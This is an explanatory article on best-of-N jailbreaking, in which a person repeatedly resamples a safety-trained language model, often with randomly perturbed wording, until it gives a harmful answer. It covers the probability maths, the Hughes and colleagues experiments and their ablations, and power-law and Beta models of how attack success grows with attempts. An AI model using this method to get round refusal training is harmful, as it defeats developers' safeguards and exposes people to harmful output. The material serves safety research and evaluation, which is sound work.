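# Best-of-N Sampling Against Safety-Trained Language Models

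## What does it mean to sample a language model many times?

Best-of-N sampling means collecting N outputs from a language model for the same request and keeping the best one. For example, a programmer might have a model write twenty versions of a function and keep one that passes the tests. The method also works on requests that a developer has trained the model to refuse. A person repeats a harmful request, often with small random changes to its wording (perturbations), until the model answers instead of refusing. Each output is called a draw or an attempt. The evaluator is whatever judges the draws and decides which to keep.

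Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so a model that refuses almost every time may still comply occasionally. Someone can sample it many times and keep only the successes.

### One prompt, many answers

A language model writes one token at a time. A token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. At each step the model computes a score for every token in a fixed vocabulary, which typically holds tens or hundreds of thousands of them. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

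probability of token i = exp(zᵢ / T) ÷ Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the score of token i, and T is the sampling temperature, which controls how random the choice is. Software called the decoder picks a token and appends it to the text, and the model then computes new scores for the longer text.

*The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026), a tutorial on randomness in AI systems, works through a toy case of a customer-service model with four possible next steps.

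| Next step | Score | Chance at T = 0.5 | Chance at T = 1 | Chance at T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up the order | 2.5 | 86.9% | 63.7% | 45.3% |
| Escalate the case | 1.35 | 8.7% | 20.2% | 25.5% |
| Ask a question | 1.0 | 4.3% | 14.2% | 21.4% |
| Deny the request | −1.0 | 0.1% | 1.9% | 7.9% |

Each step keeps the same score at every temperature. Denying the request is always the least likely step, but raising the temperature from 0.5 to 2 raises its probability from about one in a thousand to about one in thirteen. As the temperature approaches zero, nearly all the probability moves to the top-scoring token. At a temperature of exactly zero, most software always picks the most likely token, which is called greedy decoding.

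The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from the text before it. A fixed prompt therefore defines a probability distribution over all possible answers, and a draw is one sample from that distribution. With a vocabulary of 50,000, Hydari and Iqbal count about 9.5 × 10⁹³ possible continuations of twenty tokens. The softmax formula gives every one of them a positive probability because an exponential is never zero, but nearly all of these probabilities are too small to matter. Many decoders, however, discard the least likely tokens before sampling, which sets their probability to exactly zero at that step.

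Early tokens strongly affect the rest of an answer because the model computes each new token from the text before it. An answer that opens with an apology will most likely continue as a refusal.

### What refusal training changes

Developers first train a model to predict text. The resulting base model only continues the text it receives. Given a harmful question, it might produce an answer, another question or the rest of a forum thread. Developers then train the model further to refuse harmful requests, which makes it a safety-trained model.

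*Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) compares three common methods of safety training: training on example answers, training on examples that also contain reasoning about why a request is or isn't safe, and preference optimization, which pushes the model toward the better of two answers. No method achieved all three of the researchers' goals, which were refusals that don't depend on a few fragile parts of the network, no loss of general ability, and behavior that small edits can correct. They advise against treating any of the methods as a solved defense.

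The training examples can be very plain. For one experiment, *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) paired 80 harmful requests with eight short refusals, used in rotation, and 80 harmless instructions with ordinary answers. The harmless examples show the model when to help. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) requires each refusal to begin with a clear refusal statement, followed by at least two sentences of explanation.

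Training on examples like these makes some openings more likely and others less likely. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) directly measured the probability that an answer opens with a refusal in five safety-trained models. It ranged from 0.52 to 0.92. After further training on harmful examples it fell to between 0.03 and 0.07, and a defense introduced in the paper kept it between 0.34 and 0.77. A refusal opening is only a proxy for refusal, since a model can decline without a stock phrase, and a probability of 0.52 doesn't mean that the model complied the other 48% of the time. The probability never reached 0 or 1 in any of these conditions.

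Safety training can also start during pretraining. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) added safety reflections at that stage and tested the resulting base models before any fine-tuning. Attacks still succeeded 2.92% and 1.01% of the time on two versions with the reflections, compared with 9.89% on the ordinary base model.

### The evaluator and the per-draw rate

A draw counts as a success when an evaluator judges it to be one. The evaluator takes the request and the answer and returns a verdict. It can be a classifier, another language model, a person or an automatic test. In *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025), a study of how consistently models refuse, a language model classified each answer as refusal, partial help or compliance. Larsen ran two different judge models over the same 35,005 answers, and they agreed on 89.1% of them.

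*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) formalizes the procedure as a chain of three steps. An attacker turns the request into a prompt, the model produces a response, and a judge returns 1 for a success or 0 for a failure. The per-draw rate, p, is the chance that one pass through this chain returns 1 for a given request. If the attacker perturbs the request at random, p is an average over the perturbations. Because p depends on the whole chain, changing the judge, the temperature or the perturbation method can change p even if the model stays the same.

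Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, define the elicitation probability as the chance that one fixed prompt, without perturbations, produces a given behavior in one draw. They found many prompts for which this probability was above zero but below 1%, including prompts that led to a refusal on most draws.

### From one draw to N

Suppose p is the same on every draw and the draws are independent. The chance that one draw fails is 1 − p. The chance that all N fail is (1 − p) multiplied by itself N times, or (1 − p)^N. At least one success is the only other possibility, so its chance is

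1 − (1 − p)^N

Take a request with p = 1%, which a model refuses 99 times in 100.

- With N = 1, the chance of a success is 1%.
- With N = 100, it is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.
- With N = 500, it is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 99.3%.

One hundred draws that each have a 1% chance of success produce one success on average, but they don't guarantee one. About 37% of such runs contain no successes, another 37% contain exactly one, and the remaining 26% contain two or more. A tester who tries a request 100 times and sees only refusals therefore has weak evidence that the success probability p is below 1%.

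The mean wait for a first success is 1/p draws. If W is the mean wait, then W = 1 + (1 − p)W, because the first draw always happens, and with probability 1 − p it fails and the wait starts over. Solving for W gives 1/p. At p = 1%, the mean is 100 draws. The median is lower, at 69 draws, because a few very long waits pull the mean up.

Larsen sent 876 harmful requests to four small open models, with five runs at each of four temperatures, and so had 20 answers to every request from every model. At least one of the 20 answers complied in 454 of the 3,504 pairs of request and model, and for these pairs he put the median expected wait for a first compliance at 2 queries. That median therefore describes only the easiest 13% or so of pairs. Twenty draws are also too few to measure rare failures well. The lowest nonzero rate they can show is one in 20, and a request with p = 1% would show no compliance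 in about four sets of 20 out of five.

### When a repeat counts as a new attempt

The formula assumes that draws are independent, so for a given p, the outcome of one draw must not change the probability of success on the next. Each draw's conversation therefore can't include refusals from earlier draws. The assumption also fails if the provider blocks a user after several refused requests.

Repeated samples count as separate attempts only if they can differ. If the prompt is fixed and the decoder always picks the most likely token, the model should give the same answer every time, so 500 copies of one refusal amount to a single attempt. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) ran nearly this test as a baseline, repeating unperturbed harmful requests up to 500 times at temperature 0, and the success rate barely moved.

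Temperature 0 is not perfectly repeatable in practice. Servers process many users' requests together in batches, and the rounding in the arithmetic can depend on the size of the batch. When two tokens are nearly tied, a tiny rounding difference can change which one comes first, and the rest of the answer then diverges. Larsen found that at temperature 0, Llama 3.1 8B gave identical text in all five runs for 73.4% of requests, and Qwen 2.5 7B for only 17.6%. The verdicts were much steadier than the text, changing between runs for 5.1% of requests on the Llama model and 9.2% on the Qwen model, and some of those changes came from the judge. Variation in wording alone adds little, because a reworded refusal is still a refusal.

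Useful variation can come from a higher temperature, from perturbing the prompt, or from both. With greedy decoding and a perfectly repeatable server, a given prompt either always succeeds or always fails. Using a new random perturbation each time still gives independent draws, and the success probability p is then the share of perturbations that work.

The formula assumes that each draw uses a newly chosen perturbation. Suppose half of all perturbations of a request have a 2% elicitation probability and the other half have none, so that p is 1%. Someone who picks a new perturbation for each of 100 draws has a 63% chance of at least one success, as the formula predicts. Someone who picks one perturbation and samples it 100 times has only a 43% chance, less than the formula predicts, because half the time that perturbation can never succeed. Feng and colleagues assume the first case in their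 statistics, with every attempt sampling the whole chain again, from prompt to verdict.

### Does it refuse, or does it ever fail?

A model that refuses a request 99% of the time can still answer it if someone samples enough responses. Most safety tests measure only how likely the model is to refuse in a single response. Larsen found that a single response from Llama 3.1 8B matched the majority verdict over all 20 responses for 92.5% of requests, so one response is a reasonable check on what the model usually does. But if the model refuses a request 19 times and answers it once, the majority verdict is still a refusal, and a user who samples repeatedly can keep the one answer and discard the refusals.

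The standard measure for many draws is the attack success rate at N (ASR@N), the share of requests in a test set for which at least one of N draws succeeds. For example, a test set might contain three requests, A, B and C, with per-draw success rates of 20%, 1% and exactly zero.

| Draws per request (N) | Chance for A | Chance for B | Chance for C | Expected ASR@N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 1% | 0% | 7% |
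| 10 | 89% | 10% | 0% | 33% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 63% | 0% | 54% |
| 500 | over 99.9% | 99.3% | 0% | 66% |

The last column is an average over many repetitions of the test, since a single run can only score 0, 1, 2 or 3 out of 3. A tester who draws once per request would report that the model refuses 93% of the time. With 500 draws per request, the same model will almost certainly answer two of the three requests at least once. The curve climbs quickly and then flattens because the requests have different rates, and the level where it flattens can't be predicted from the 93% figure. With enough draws, the model would eventually answer request C too if the example didn't set its rate to exactly zero.

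N can be large even when nobody is deliberately selecting among samples. Jones and colleagues note that evaluation sets usually contain hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models handle billions a day. For n different prompts with elicitation probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ), which reduces to the earlier formula when all the probabilities are equal. A behavior with a one-in-a-million chance on every prompt has about a 63% chance of appearing at least once in a million prompts.

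Someone who samples one request many times and selects a harmful answer concentrates those odds on that request. Hughes and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, gave harmful answers to 0.6% of their test requests when asked once in plain wording, and to 78% within 10,000 perturbed attempts. Anyone who relies on a safety-trained model's refusal rate therefore has to consider how well a high rate predicts the model's behavior when someone else selects its outputs.

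## What did the best-of-N experiments do, and where did the successes come from?

The 78% figure for Claude 3.5 Sonnet comes from the experiment that gave best-of-N jailbreaking its name. Jailbreaking means getting a model to answer a request that its developer trained it to refuse. Hughes and colleagues released the study in December 2024 and presented it at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, in 2025. In the conference version, they kept the same headline numbers and added that the method also works on o1, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before it answers.

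All the models in the study date from 2024, and their developers have since released several generations of successors, so the success rates are out of date. The ablations, which remove one part of the method to see how much it contributed, are more useful today. Here the parts are two sources of randomness. A model can word its answer differently each time it receives the same prompt, and it can also answer differently because a perturbation changed how it interpreted the prompt.

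### Up to 10,000 attempts per request

The experiments used 159 direct requests for harmful help from HarmBench, a public collection that researchers use to compare attacks and defenses. Hughes and colleagues left out HarmBench's requests for copyrighted text and those that come with a passage of background material.

For each request, a program made random changes to the request, sent the result to the model, and passed the answer to GPT-4o, which graded it as harmful or harmless. The program repeated these steps until GPT-4o graded an answer harmful, up to a limit of 10,000 attempts. The changes affected the characters of a written request, the appearance of a request shown as an image, or the sound of a spoken one, but had to leave the request intelligible. The researchers needed access only to the models' inputs and outputs.

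The researchers then read every answer that GPT-4o had flagged and threw out the false alarms. They counted an answer as a success if it gave even incomplete information relevant to the harmful request. A false alarm ended the loop, so the request counted as a failure even though it had attempts left. This lowers the final success rates somewhat.

A single run gives only one count of how many attempts each request took to succeed, and that count depends partly on luck. Repeating runs of this size would have been expensive, so Hughes and colleagues simulated the repeats by bootstrapping, or resampling data already collected. They shuffled each request's recorded attempts, noted where the success fell, and averaged the results of 100 shuffles. Suppose a request first succeeded on attempt 200. Its record holds 199 failures and one success, and after shuffling, the success is equally likely to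 land in any of the 200 places, so the request counts as half a success at N = 100.

Reshuffling can move a success earlier than it happened, but never later. A request that succeeded on attempt 50 counts as a success at N = 100 in every reshuffled history, although a second real run might have needed 300 attempts. Success rates at intermediate values of N are therefore probably too high. Reshuffling doesn't affect the rates at the final N, because every recorded success falls within the full run in any order.

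### Success rates on six models from 2024

The table gives the share of the 159 written requests for which at least one of N perturbed attempts succeeded, rounded to whole percentages.

| Model | N = 100 | N = 1,000 | N = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 64% | 85% | 95% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 66% | 85% | 92% |
| GPT-4o | 49% | 74% | 89% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 41% | 63% | 78% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 18% | 42% | 64% |
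| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 11% | 30% | 50% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered one of 159 requests (0.6%) when asked once in plain wording, and Gemini 1.5 Pro answered none. A test with one attempt per request would have rated the two models as practically equal. After 100 perturbed attempts per request, Claude had answered 41% and Gemini 11%, and the gap was still wide after 10,000.

The attack succeeded least often against the Gemini models, even though the researchers had switched off Google's optional safety filter, reasoning that someone trying to misuse the models would do the same. The success rate was 94% against Meta's freely available 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 52% against a version of Llama with an added defense.

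Requests shown as images succeeded less often than written ones on the same model. After 7,200 attempts, GPT-4o gave harmful answers to 56% of the image requests, compared with 87% of the written ones. Success rates for image requests ranged from 25% on Gemini 1.5 Pro to 88% on Claude 3 Opus. Spoken requests succeeded 59% to 87% of the time across four models that accept audio. On Gemini 1.5 Pro, they succeeded more often than written requests, by about 10 percentage points.

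In the audio experiments, the researchers also applied one type of change at a time to recordings of the requests, over a wide range of strengths. No single change raised the success rate by more than about 5 points. The high success rates came from trying thousands of random variations.

### The same words 500 times

The first ablation removed the perturbations. Hughes and colleagues sent each request unchanged 500 times at a sampling temperature of 1, so only the wording of the answers could vary. They compared the results with those from 500 perturbed attempts.

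The perturbed attempts did much better on every model, but the size of the gap is uncertain because the published figures conflict. In their main text, Hughes and colleagues give success rates after 500 perturbed attempts of 24% for Gemini 1.5 Pro, 56% for GPT-4o and 68% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Their fuller table gives 23%, 66% and 57%, so the text seems to have swapped the last two. They also report in the text that these rates are 3.5, 22 and 3.5 times those for unperturbed requests. If the last two multiples are swapped as well, the 22-fold gain belongs to Sonnet rather than GPT-4o. Either way, unperturbed resampling reached about 7% on Gemini 1.5 Pro, about 3% on one of the other two models, and between 16% and 19% on the other.

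The image figures are also inconsistent. Hughes and colleagues report a 56% success rate for Sonnet at N = 500 in one place and 33% at N = 7,200 in another. These can't both be right, since the success rate can't fall as attempts accumulate. At baseline, Sonnet never gave a harmful answer to the plain image version of any request. With audio, perturbed attempts succeeded 3 times as often as unperturbed ones on GPT-4o and 4.75 times as often on Gemini 1.5 Pro.

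Resampling without perturbations gets some harmful answers, so random variation in the model's answers is enough for some requests. Hughes and colleagues cite Huang and colleagues (2023) as a forerunner of this part of the method. Huang and colleagues elicited harmful answers by varying the decoding settings, which control how the software picks each token.

Hughes and colleagues think perturbations help because they make the model's possible answers more varied. With a new perturbation on every attempt, the chance of at least one success depends only on N and on p, the elicitation probability averaged over perturbations, so variety helps only if it raises p. It tends to do so when the original request has an elicitation probability close to zero, because that probability has much more room to rise than to fall.

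Suppose a request succeeds once in 10,000 attempts in its original wording, while 99 of every 100 perturbed versions never succeed and the remaining one succeeds 20% of the time. The average success rate over perturbations is then 0.2%, 20 times the original rate, even though most perturbations make the request less likely to succeed. Over 500 attempts, the original wording has about a 5% chance of succeeding at least once, compared with about 63% if each attempt uses a fresh perturbation.

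Another explanation is that perturbations weaken refusals in general. Developers train refusals mainly on ordinarily written requests, so models might refuse any oddly written request slightly less reliably. Both explanations predict that perturbed attempts will succeed more often than unperturbed ones, but they differ on what happens when someone samples a successful prompt again. A later ablation tested this difference.

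### Turning the temperature down

In the second ablation, Hughes and colleagues reran the full experiment at temperature 0, which removed most of the randomness in the answers. They kept the perturbations and made up to 10,000 attempts per written request.

The success rate fell on every model, often by very little, with drops ranging from 0.7% for Claude 3 Opus to 27.7% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. It fell more for spoken requests, possibly because audio models filter their input heavily, which reduces the effect of the perturbations.

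Together, the two ablations cover the four possible combinations for written requests.

| | Temperature 0 | Temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording every time (500 attempts) | Almost no gain from repeating, except on Gemini 1.5 Pro | Some gain from repeating |
| New perturbation every time (up to 10,000 attempts) | Between 0.7% and 27.7% below the result at temperature 1 | Highest success rate |

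On most of the models, random changes to the prompt were enough to produce most of the successes, since they worked even when the wording of the answer could hardly vary. Random variation in the answer's wording achieved much less on its own. The top row used far fewer attempts than the bottom row, so we can't tell from the table what the original prompt would have achieved after 10,000 attempts.

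Larsen's runs show the effect of temperature without perturbations. On Llama 3.1 8B, the share of requests whose verdict changed between runs rose from 5.1% at temperature 0 to 23.6% at temperature 1, and on Gemma 3 12B it rose from 4.9% to 12.6%, though the judge accounts for some of the changes. The share of compliant answers didn't rise with temperature. It was lowest at temperature 1, where Larsen suggests that the models were writing less coherent answers. Someone who samples repeatedly can still gain from a higher temperature, because the verdicts vary more between draws.

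### Sampling a successful prompt again

Hughes and colleagues took perturbed prompts that had already produced a harmful answer and sent each one, unchanged, to the same model another 100 times. At temperature 1, the prompts produced harmful answers again on average only 30% of the time for text, 25% for images and 15% for audio.

The results for text differed a lot between models.

| Model | Repeat success at temperature 1 | Repeat success at temperature 0 |
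|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 46.0% | 51.7% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 44.7% | 50.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 26.4% | 28.7% |
| GPT-4o | 24.3% | 27.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 15.5% | 23.4% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 14.9% | 15.0% |

These rows average about 29% at temperature 1 and 33% at temperature 0. Hughes and colleagues report averages of 32% and 47%, which don't match their rows.

The researchers conclude that the method exploits randomness and doesn't discover prompts that work reliably. The repeat rates support the second claim, since no model reached 50% at temperature 1. They also show that the successful prompts were more effective than average. If a request needs around 100 attempts, each attempt has about a 1% chance of success. If all the perturbations were equally good, a successful one would also work again about 1% of the time, but the observed repeat rates are 15 to 46 times higher.

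The repeat rate can also be used to divide the credit between the two kinds of chance. Hughes and colleagues don't do this calculation, but it needs only their figures and some algebra. Call the elicitation probability of one perturbed prompt q. The per-draw rate p is the average of q over all perturbations. A perturbation with twice the q is twice as likely to be the one behind a success, so successful prompts lean toward high values of q. Their average repeat rate, R, is therefore

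R = (average of q²) ÷ (average of q)

Each attempt either succeeds or fails, and the variance of such an outcome is p(1 − p). The part of the variance that comes from differences between perturbations is the average of q² minus p², which equals p(R − p). Dividing the second by the first gives the share of the variation that comes from which perturbation happened to come up:

share from the perturbation = (R − p) ÷ (1 − p)

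When p is very small, this share is almost exactly R. If all perturbations have the same q, R equals p and the share is zero, so success depends only on how the model words its answer. If each perturbation either always or never works, R is 100% and success depends only on the perturbation. For text, R averages about 30%, so roughly 30% of the variation in outcomes comes from the prompt and 70% from the sampling of the answer. The prompt's share is nearer to 45% on the Claude models and about 15% on the Gemini models. The split is rough because it averages over many requests, each with its own p.

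R is far above p, so a small number of perturbations must work much better than the rest. If perturbations only weakened refusals slightly and evenly, they would all work about equally well and R would be close to p. A general weakening could still contribute, but it can't be the whole explanation for why perturbations work.

At temperature 0, most prompts, when repeated, produced a harmful answer either nearly every time or almost never. Rounding differences between runs could explain the small remainder.

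The averages at temperature 0 therefore approximate the share of successful prompts for which the model's top-ranked tokens lead to a harmful answer. For the Claude models, that share is about half. For the other half, the model would normally have refused, and the successful answer came from a less likely choice of words. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, the share is only about 15%. This fits the temperature ablation, where Gemini 1.5 Pro lost the most and Claude 3 Opus lost the least.

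### Nothing in common among the successful perturbations

If successful perturbations shared some feature, a developer could train the model against that feature or filter it out. Hughes and colleagues looked for such a feature in the written requests. They showed the models lists of perturbed prompts that had worked and lists that had failed, and asked them to describe each list. The models described no difference between them.

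The researchers could search more directly with audio, because each change to a recording has a measurable strength. They found no significant relationship between the strengths used in successful attempts and the content of the requests. They also tried and failed to find one set of audio changes that would work for many different requests.

Asking a language model to describe two lists is a weak way to find a pattern, especially one that combines many small features. The repeat rates show that some perturbations work much better than others for a given request, so something about them must affect the model's response. The experiments show only that these searches could not detect it. A defense that tries to recognize successful perturbations would have to solve the same problem.

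### Some requests are harder on every model

The requests were much more predictable. Hughes and colleagues measured each request's difficulty by the number of attempts before the first success, and ranked the 159 requests from easiest to hardest on each model. Requests that never succeeded tied for last. They then compared the rankings with a Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated.

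The correlations between different models were typically between 0.6 and 0.8. To see how high they could reasonably be, the researchers repeated the experiment on GPT-4o mini with different random seeds, and the correlations between those runs were 0.78 and 0.86. Rankings from two companies' models therefore agreed almost as well as rankings from two runs of one model.

The ranking of requests is stable, but the number of attempts a single request took often varied by several orders of magnitude between models and runs. Correlations based on the log of the number of attempts were generally lower than rank correlations. Luck alone produces much of the variation in attempts. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, about one run in twenty succeeds within five attempts, and about one in twenty still hasn't succeeded after 298. The number of attempts in one run is therefore a poor estimate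 of how resistant a model is to a particular request, while a ranking over 159 requests averages out much of the luck.

The same requests might be hard on every model for at least two reasons. Developers may agree on which topics are most dangerous and train refusals on those topics most thoroughly. GPT-4o also judged the answers from every model, so if it rarely rated answers to a request as harmful, that request would look hard on all of them. The correlations can't distinguish between these explanations.

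Larsen's results suggest that a request's topic affects how consistent a model's answers are. He sorted his requests into categories by keyword and counted a request as unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 answers received the same verdict. On Llama 3.1 8B, 89% of the 112 copyright requests were unstable, but none of the 15 requests about self-harm were. He suggests that instability is greatest where the boundary of harm is unclear. Hughes and colleagues left out copyright requests, so their success rates don't depend on the topic where small models are least consistent.

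The ranking of requests by difficulty was different for one model in the study, a version of Llama with circuit breakers, which are a defense built into the network itself. Its correlations with the other models were only 0.3 to 0.5. The defense seems to have changed which requests were hard, as well as making the model harder to break overall.

### What later tests have measured

Feng and colleagues ran the closest replication, using the same 159 HarmBench requests and the same kind of text perturbations, with 1,000 attempts per request. They tested GPT-4.1 mini, which OpenAI released in April 2025, and Llama 3.1 8B from 2024. They scored every answer with two automatic judges.

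| Model | Success at N = 1,000, first judge | Success at N = 1,000, second judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 93% | 89% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 98% | 88% |

In the original study, GPT-4o mini reached 85% at N = 1,000. The two experiments graded answers differently, so the small rise may not be real, but there is no sign that the newer model was harder to break by this method. Changing the judge moved the Llama result by 10 points, more than the difference between the two models under either judge.

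Repeated attempts raise success rates less in some other tests of 2025 models. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) reports results for a single query and for a limited budget of queries, using prompts that attackers had optimized on other models. On Claude Sonnet 4, three of the four types of prompt gained less than 2 percentage points from the extra queries, and the most successful of those three went from 3.3% to 5%. The fourth type went from 12% to 44%. The gain from repeating an attempt therefore depends heavily on the prompt, and a low success rate on the first try doesn't show how large that gain will be.

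For models from 2026, the closest figures are success rates per attempt. In *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026), fixed methods of disguising the text of a request led to harmful answers in 0.17% of attempts on Claude Opus 4.8 and 0.04% on Claude Fable 5, with roughly 50,000 attempts on each. An ASR@N can't be calculated from these averages, because it depends on how the successes were spread among the requests. Eighty successes would give the same average whether they came from one request or 80. Hughes and colleagues gave each request thousands of freshly perturbed attempts on the 2024 models, but neither of these 2026 studies did.

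## Why does the success rate grow slowly with N, and how far can the curve be extended?

For a single request, the chance that all N draws fail, (1 − p)^N, falls exponentially with N. The success rate over a whole test set rises much more slowly. After 100 perturbed attempts per request, Claude 3.5 Sonnet hadn't given a harmful answer to 59% of the 159 requests that Hughes and colleagues used. If every request had the same per-draw success rate, ten times as many attempts would have cut that share to 0.59¹⁰, or about 0.5%. The measured share was 37% after 1,000 attempts and 22% after 10,000.

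Hughes and colleagues found that a simple formula describes this slow growth on almost every model they tested:

−log ASR@N ≈ a × N^(−b)

The logarithm is natural, and the researchers fitted the constants a and b separately for each model and type of request. The left side is zero when the success rate is 100% and grows as the success rate falls. The formula is a power law, so multiplying N by ten always divides −log ASR by the same number, which gives a straight line on log-log axes. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, −log ASR is 0.89 at N = 100, 0.46 at N = 1,000 and 0.25 at N = 10,000, roughly halving at each step.

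### Only the hardest requests remain

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) showed in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* that an average of exponential curves can look like a power law. Several of the researchers behind the best-of-N experiments, including Hughes, took part in this study. For each of the 159 harmful requests, −log of the success rate fell exponentially with N, but −log of the average success rate over all requests fell as a power law. The team found the same contrast in 128 math problems that small open models had attempted many times, so the pattern isn't specific to refusals.

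The success rate grows slowly with N because requests differ in difficulty. Suppose a test set has four requests, with per-draw success rates of 10%, 1%, 0.1% and 0.01%. The table gives the chance that each is still unanswered after N draws.

| N | p = 10% | p = 1% | p = 0.1% | p = 0.01% | Average unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 35% | 90% | 99% | 99.9% | 81% |
| 100 | under 0.1% | 37% | 90% | 99% | 57% |
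| 1,000 | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 37% | 90% | 32% |
| 10,000 | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 37% | 9% |
| 100,000 | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 0.001% |

Each column falls quickly once N passes 1/p. The average falls slowly until N = 10,000 because the easy requests succeed early, and further draws can only help with requests that have much lower success rates.

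After N draws, a request has almost certainly succeeded if its p is well above 1/N, and almost certainly hasn't if its p is well below 1/N. The share of requests still unanswered is therefore close to the share whose p is below about 1/N. If the share of requests with p below x is proportional to x^b, the unanswered share is proportional to N^(−b), a power law.

Schaeffer and colleagues prove an exact version. Suppose that near zero the density of requests with rate p is C × p^(b−1), for some constant C. The unanswered share is the average of (1 − p)^N over this density. For small p, (1 − p)^N is nearly e^(−Np), and writing u for Np turns the average into

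N^(−b) × C × ∫ u^(b−1) e^(−u) du

The remaining integral is the gamma function Γ(b), which doesn't depend on N, so the unanswered share approaches C × Γ(b) × N^(−b). Under mild conditions the converse also holds, and a true power law with exponent b can only come from a density of this shape.

The exponent b thus describes how the success rates of the hardest requests are distributed near zero. It is 1 if the rates are spread evenly from zero upward, and below 1 if many of them are close to zero, in which case the curve climbs slowly. Since b depends on which requests are in the test set, adding fifty requests that the model almost never answers would flatten the curve without any change to the model.

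For one model in the best-of-N experiments, Llama 3 8B, −log ASR fell faster than any power law allows. Schaeffer and colleagues explain that every request succeeded within the attempt limit, so none had a success rate near zero for that model. But Hughes and colleagues report a final success rate of 94% for it. The difference may come from the false alarms that their human reviewers threw out.

A test set won't necessarily contain the right mix of difficulties for a power law. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that power laws are still common because benchmark designers deliberately choose problems that are neither all easy nor all impossible, and because researchers are more likely to report a clear pattern than a messy curve.

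### The Beta distribution as a worked case

Feng and colleagues choose a specific shape for the spread of rates, which makes it possible to calculate ASR@N. They assume that per-draw rates across requests follow a Beta distribution, a family of curves on the range from 0 to 1 with two parameters, α and β. Its density is

p^(α−1) × (1 − p)^(β−1) ÷ B(α, β)

where B(α, β) is the constant that makes the total probability equal 1. The mean rate is α ÷ (α + β). Near zero the density behaves like p^(α−1), so α plays the part of b.

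The unanswered share is the average of (1 − p)^N over this density. Multiplying the density by (1 − p)^N only raises the second exponent from β − 1 to β + N − 1, so the integral is again a Beta constant:

1 − ASR@N = B(α, β + N) ÷ B(α, β) = [Γ(α + β) ÷ Γ(β)] × [Γ(β + N) ÷ Γ(α + β + N)]

The gamma function extends factorials to numbers between the whole ones, with Γ(n) = (n − 1)! for whole n. When N is large, the last bracket is close to N^(−α). This is easiest to see when α is a whole number, since the bracket is then 1 divided by a product of α factors that are each close to N. The result is

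1 − ASR@N ≈ [Γ(α + β) ÷ Γ(β)] × N^(−α)

Feng and colleagues use α = 0.4 and β = 4 in a simulation. With these values, the mean per-draw rate is 0.4 ÷ 4.4, or about 9%, and the constant in front of N^−α is Γ(4.4) ÷ Γ(4), or about 1.69. At N = 100, the unanswered share is about 1.69 × 100^−0.4, or 27%, so ASR@100 is about 73%. At N = 1,000, ASR is about 89%. The table uses the exact expression and compares it with a test set in which every request has the mean rate.

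| N | ASR@N, rates spread with α = 0.4, β = 4 | ASR@N, every request at 9.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1% | 9.1% |
| 10 | 40.7% | 61.4% |
| 100 | 73.6% | over 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 89.4% | over 99.9% |
| 10,000 | 95.8% | over 99.9% |

A tester who draws once per request cannot tell the two test sets apart. In the first set, though, about 30% of requests have a per-draw success rate below 1%, and about 12% have one below 0.1%. These requests keep the curve from reaching 100%.

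Under the same model, a request that has failed j times in a row has an expected per-draw success rate of α ÷ (α + β + j). In the example, this rate starts at 9.1% and drops to 0.38% after 100 failures and 0.04% after 1,000. The expected rate falls because the failures are evidence that the request was one of the hard ones from the start, not because the request itself has changed.

When ASR is close to 100%, −log ASR is almost equal to 1 − ASR, so the Beta result and the power law that Hughes and colleagues fitted become the same formula, with b = α and a = Γ(α + β) ÷ Γ(β). The two quantities move apart as ASR falls. At an ASR of 50%, −log ASR is 0.69 and 1 − ASR is 0.50, and at 11%, the rate for Gemini 1.5 Pro after 100 attempts, they are 2.2 and 0.89. Because of this difference, a straight line in one form is a slightly bent line in the other.

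A small α means that risk grows slowly at large N. In Feng and colleagues' formula, drawing ten times as many samples divides the unanswered share by 10^α, which is 10 when α = 1, 2.5 when α = 0.4 and only 1.4 when α = 0.15. In one remark they mistakenly write the opposite, that a small α means risk grows rapidly with N.

The paper's measurements agree with the formula. On GPT-4.1 mini, it compared random perturbations with additions written by a model trained for attacks. The trained attacker had a higher average success rate per draw (about 27%, compared with 15% for random perturbations) but a smaller α (0.16, compared with 0.37). Random perturbations overtook it by N = 15, and at N = 1,000 they succeeded on 93% of requests, compared with 75% for the trained attacker. A ranking of attack methods or defenses based on a single attempt can therefore reverse when repeated attempts are allowed.

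The ranking of two models can also change as N grows. Under random perturbations, the fitted average success rate per draw was about 5% for Llama 3.1 8B and 15% for GPT-4.1 mini, so Llama looked more resistant. But by N = 1,000, Llama had answered more of the test set than GPT-4.1 mini under one judge and about the same share under the other. Llama's success rates varied less across requests, and fewer were close to zero.

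### Forecasting many draws from a few

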